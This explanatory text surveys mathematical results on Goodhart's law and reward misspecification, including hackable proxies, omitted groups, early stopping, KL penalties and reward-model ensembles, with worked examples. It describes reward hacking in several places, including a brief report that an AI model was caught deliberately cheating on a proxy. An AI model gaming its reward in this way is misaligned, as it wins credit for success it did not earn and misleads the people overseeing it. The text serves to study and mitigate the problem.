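Even when a developer chooses the groups, weights and aggregation rule carefully, the resulting reward only approximates the true objective. Some errors in the reward do little harm however hard a system optimises it, while others ruin the outcome. Several mathematical results help to distinguish these two kinds of error.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

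David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail once it becomes a target. The descriptions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), and the examples are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, and a high score partly reflects the difference | The villages with the best results in a health survey are partly those with lucky samples |
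| Extremal | The relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | Average income tracks a town's well-being until one billionaire supplies most of it |
| Causal | Proxy and goal move together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Healthier districts have more gyms, but gyms that nobody uses make no district healthier |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the proxy | One group's leaders coach members to overstate their needs in a survey that allocates aid |

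According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy correlated with the goal. Adversarial failures depend on how capable the system is. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their over-optimisation curves might not hold for stronger models. The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that some models can now game a proxy deliberately.

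### When the error is ordinary noise

Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. An item with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because on average half of an unusual score is luck. More generally, for a proxy value m,

expected true value = m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that the same factor governs the average of all items above a high threshold, provided that a is larger than b.

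This kind of error leads the designer to expect too much from the chosen item, but the optimiser still chooses the item with the highest expected true value. Each item's expected true value is half its score, so an item that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. Halving every score would correct the forecast without changing the order.

The order does change when the noise differs between groups. Suppose two groups of scholarship applicants have the same distribution of ability, with variance 1, but the test's error has variance 1 in group A and 3 in group B. At a score of 4, the expected ability is 2 in A and 1 in B. Yet a cut-off at 4 admits about 2.3 per cent of B and 0.23 per cent of A, so it favours the group that the test measures less accurately. Multiplying A's scores by a half and B's by a quarter fixes the ranking, but the designer has to know how noisy the test is in each group.

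Errors that are negatively correlated with the true value can be worse than noise. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the factor is −0.25, and an item with a proxy value of 4 has an expected true value of −1.

### What happens to a group the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a proxy leaves out part of what people want. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one of the L.

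If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This happens even though the proxy doesn't penalise the omitted attributes.

An attribute can be a group's welfare. Suppose groups A and B share 20 units of resources, each group's welfare is the natural logarithm of what it gets, and the proxy counts only A's welfare.

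| Units for A | Units for B | Proxy (A's welfare) | True total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1.61 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| 19 | 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 19.99 | 0.01 | 3.00 | −1.61 |

The true total rises at first, because A started with less. It then falls without limit as B's share approaches zero, while the proxy barely changes.

A second theorem gives the condition for losses of this kind. For any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a bounded set, so a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any chosen level. Diminishing returns tend to produce the condition. If the true objective were instead the plain sum of resources,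 it would equal 20 in every row of the table, and B's ruin would not count as a loss.

Two small changes to the example limit the damage. A guaranteed minimum of 5 units for B stops the decline at the third row. If B's welfare has a weight of 0.05 instead of zero, the optimiser leaves B about 0.95 units, because the last units are worth so much to B. That is still harsh, but it shows that a very small weight has a very different effect from a weight of zero when returns diminish. The zero weight in equality times productivity is less dangerous than B's because it applies to whoever is richest, and a rich worker who loses enough coins moves to a rank with a positive weight.

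The theorem does not apply where attributes don't compete. If a second group can read a translated leaflet with almost no loss to the first, leaving the second group out of the reward creates no incentive for the optimiser to harm it.

### Why few proxies are unhackable

A designer might hope for an incomplete proxy that can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

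J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected scores under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it, because any set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner.

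The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the attic on half the days, and nothing on the others, scores 0.5 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the first. The same problem could arise with three groups waiting for a service that keeps records on only two of them.

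Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of behaviour is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because an expected score is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy.

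Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies, but ordinary training searches a continuous range. The definition of unhackable is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy fails it if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even though training may never encounter that pair. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on a proxy being unhackable, but it gives little indication of how much harm to expect.

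### The geometry of a rise and fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why the true reward so often rises before it falls. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that each policy is a point in a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and training moves the point as far as possible in the proxy's direction. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree, and an angle of zero means they rank all policies alike.

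As long as the point is inside the solid and the angle is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. At a face, the point can't continue straight ahead, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

In a linear example with two groups, A and B are the benefits the groups receive, and the budget requires 2A + B to be at most 14. The true objective is A + B, but the proxy mistakenly gives A three times B's weight.

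| Stage of training | A | B | Proxy, 3A + B | True objective, A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Reaches the budget limit | 6 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Slides along the limit to the end | 7 | 0 | 21 | 7 |

Up to the limit, both groups gain. Beyond it, the proxy's last point costs B both of its remaining units.

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues compares the proxy's gain with the distance travelled. Training should stop before the first step for which

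proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) · (length of the proxy's direction vector),

where θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between proxy and truth. In the example, the angle is about 27 degrees and the proxy's length is √10, so the threshold is about 1.41. The first stretch gains 3.16 per unit of distance and the second only 0.45, so the rule stops at the budget limit. When the gain per unit falls below the threshold, at least one possible true reward within the angle would get worse.

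In tests on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward would fall.

Small errors in a proxy can also cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which reaching a goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent next to the goal, the agent can get a higher proxy reward by staying there. With M at 100 and a wait of 50 steps, reaching the goal repeatedly yields about 2 per step, while staying next to it yields 5. A job programme that receives a small credit for each month a person spends in training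 could keep people in training for the same reason.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How far a designer can safely optimise a noisy proxy depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. Errors have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of a large error divides its frequency by a fixed factor.

As an extreme case, suppose candidates' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy matches them exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 10 extra points.

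| Share of candidates selected | Average true value of those selected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |

Selecting the top 0.1 per cent finds only the flukes, whose average is no better than that of candidates picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study less artificial errors. When goal and error are both normal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates shrinks to zero extremely slowly, and selecting harder keeps improving the goal. When the goal has a ceiling and the error is exponential, selecting harder eventually brings no further gain. When the error follows a power law instead, selecting harder first raises the goal, then brings it back down to its average without selection. As a rough guide for such errors, they suggest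 that selecting fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, and that safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

A proxy can still work under optimisation if the goal's true values are heavy-tailed. When extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, the highest proxy scores mostly reflect high true values.

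These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail at lower levels. Maximising the proxy then drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. An audit that compared the mean or variance of the errors between groups would not detect this problem.

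Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In it, doubling the selection threshold divides the expected goal by about 4 for one power law and by about 8 for another with a lighter tail. The lighter tail gives the worse result here, so checking the tail alone is not enough.

A feedback loop may produce such errors in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how much its content changes the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539. This is one simple simulation, but it resembles the common practice of choosing a feed by testing many versions on past data.

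### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that writing a reward complete enough to avoid catastrophe would take an impractical amount of information when the agent is very capable and its reward is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, which lies between the value of uninformed behaviour and the much lower value of optimising an unrelated reward. An example of uninformed behaviour is an untrained robot that falls over and does little harm, and an example of optimising an unrelated reward is a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to meet an arbitrary goal.

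To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D / p bits of information about the true reward.

Here a capable agent has some chance of bringing about each outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what optimising an unrelated reward would achieve. The division by p reflects the need for fallback plans, because the best outcome on the designer's list is usually out of reach.

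The size of the bound depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated reward achieves 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer then needs 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for a coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each safe outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte, the unrelated reward would have to achieve one over a number with nearly five trillion digits, instead of 0.01.

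The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People generalise better than that, since "keep the power on" rules out countless outcomes at once. A second theorem lets the designer judge whole categories of outcome, but the argument that this saves little assumes that a category is about as hard to reach as each outcome in it. A capable agent could nearly always find some way to reach a broad category such as "the power stays on", and the bound would then be small. The result clearly explains how competence can turn a harmless error into a disaster, but it is weaker evidence that this would happen with every practical reward.

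Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information a designer can provide, some proxy does better than uninformed behaviour when optimised by some limited amount. This holds provided that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation to use.

### Stopping early

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues guarantees that the true reward never falls during training, provided the bound on the angle is correct. If the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as without the rule. A designer can estimate the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but in large systems both the angle and the distances take a lot of computation. Measured over-optimisation curves for language models also show a peak, though finding it required a stand-in for the true objective.

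Stopping early limits the damage from wrong weights but doesn't correct them. In the flat example, stopping early gives a true score of 8 instead of 7, but giving everything to B would score 14. If A had begun with 15 of the 20 shared units in the earlier example, the first step would have lowered total welfare, so the best time to stop would have been before training.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

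Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty improved the traffic controller, study proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations a trusted policy visits. The correlation yields a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations over those situations, and let r be their correlation there. Let D now be the average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)², the same kind of distance that distributionally robust optimisation uses. Then

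true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · D)) / r.

If r is 0.8 and D is 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.45 ensures a true gain of at least 0.19. If the policy drifts to D = 1 and the proxy gain reaches only 0.5, the bound is about −0.13, so the true reward may have fallen.

The choice of distance matters. Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence, but Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that this penalty can fail when the proxy's rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the trusted model gives a certain answer once in a trillion times, and the proxy mistakenly assigns it a reward of a million. A new model that gives this answer once in 1,000 times raises the average proxy reward by 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Its other answers are unchanged, so the higher proxy reward brings no real improvement. The squared distance D for the same change is about a million, so a penalty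 on D would prevent it.

This defence prevents the system from departing far from the trusted policy, even where doing so would help. It also requires a trusted policy that performs well. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore concentrate on tasks where no such policy is available.

Keeping a policy close to a trusted one does little for a group with the wrong weight. If the trusted policy already neglects the group, the penalty for moving away from it helps to preserve the neglect. The correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is also an average, so it can still be 0.96 when the proxy is perfect for 98 per cent of cases and exactly reversed for the other 2 per cent.

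### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can train several reward models and use their average, or their lowest score, as the reward. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. If four models have independent errors, each with variance 1, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to 1/4. An item with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected true value of 3.2, compared with 2 for a single model.

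Errors that all the models share don't average out. If half of each error's variance is common to every model, four models raise the expected value only to about 2.5, and adding more can't raise it above 2.7. Using the lowest score guards against answers that a single model overrates, but it also penalises good answers that a single model underrates. There is no general guarantee, and the developer pays for training and running every model.

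An ensemble of reward models trained on the same pooled comparisons inherits the group weights implicit in them. Training each model on a different group's judgements would help reveal disagreement between groups. Taking the lowest score would then be a worst-group rule, so the developer would have changed how the groups' judgements are aggregated as well as the proxy's error.

### Revising the reward during use

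The results on omitted attributes and on catastrophe both assume that the designer fixes the proxy once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace it at regular intervals. The person chooses the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, lets the system run for a while, and then chooses again. In the example with 20 shared units, one more unit is initially worth about 1/5 to A and 1/15 to B, so the proxy should count A. The person should stop the system once each group has 10 units.

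Letting a person update the reward while the system runs guarantees improvement only if the system reduces attributes missing from the reward solely to raise ones it includes, moves slowly enough for the person to react, and leaves the person able to change the reward. If the system might destroy resources, the only choice safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate part of the work. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, collects judgements of which of its trips are better or worse than those of a reference policy, learns a correction to add to the proxy, and then repeats these steps. The training favours leaving the proxy unchanged where it already ranks a pair of trips correctly. Where the proxy is wrong, the training favours lowering the worse trip's score over raising the better one's, because designers more often overrate bad behaviour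 than underrate good behaviour.

On the reward-hacking tasks of Pan and colleagues, this method matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the researchers simulated the preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the tests don't measure how reliably people would notice a fault. The method can also miss a fault if none of the trips it compares contains the bad behaviour.

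Revising the proxy can correct the group weights, unlike stopping optimisation early or staying close to the starting point. But the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model already knows how much another unit is worth to each group, which is most of what they need to choose the weights. If the revisions come from pooled comparisons instead, a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones in every round. The people whose interests the proxy omits therefore need a say in the revisions, and someone has to decide how much their objections count.
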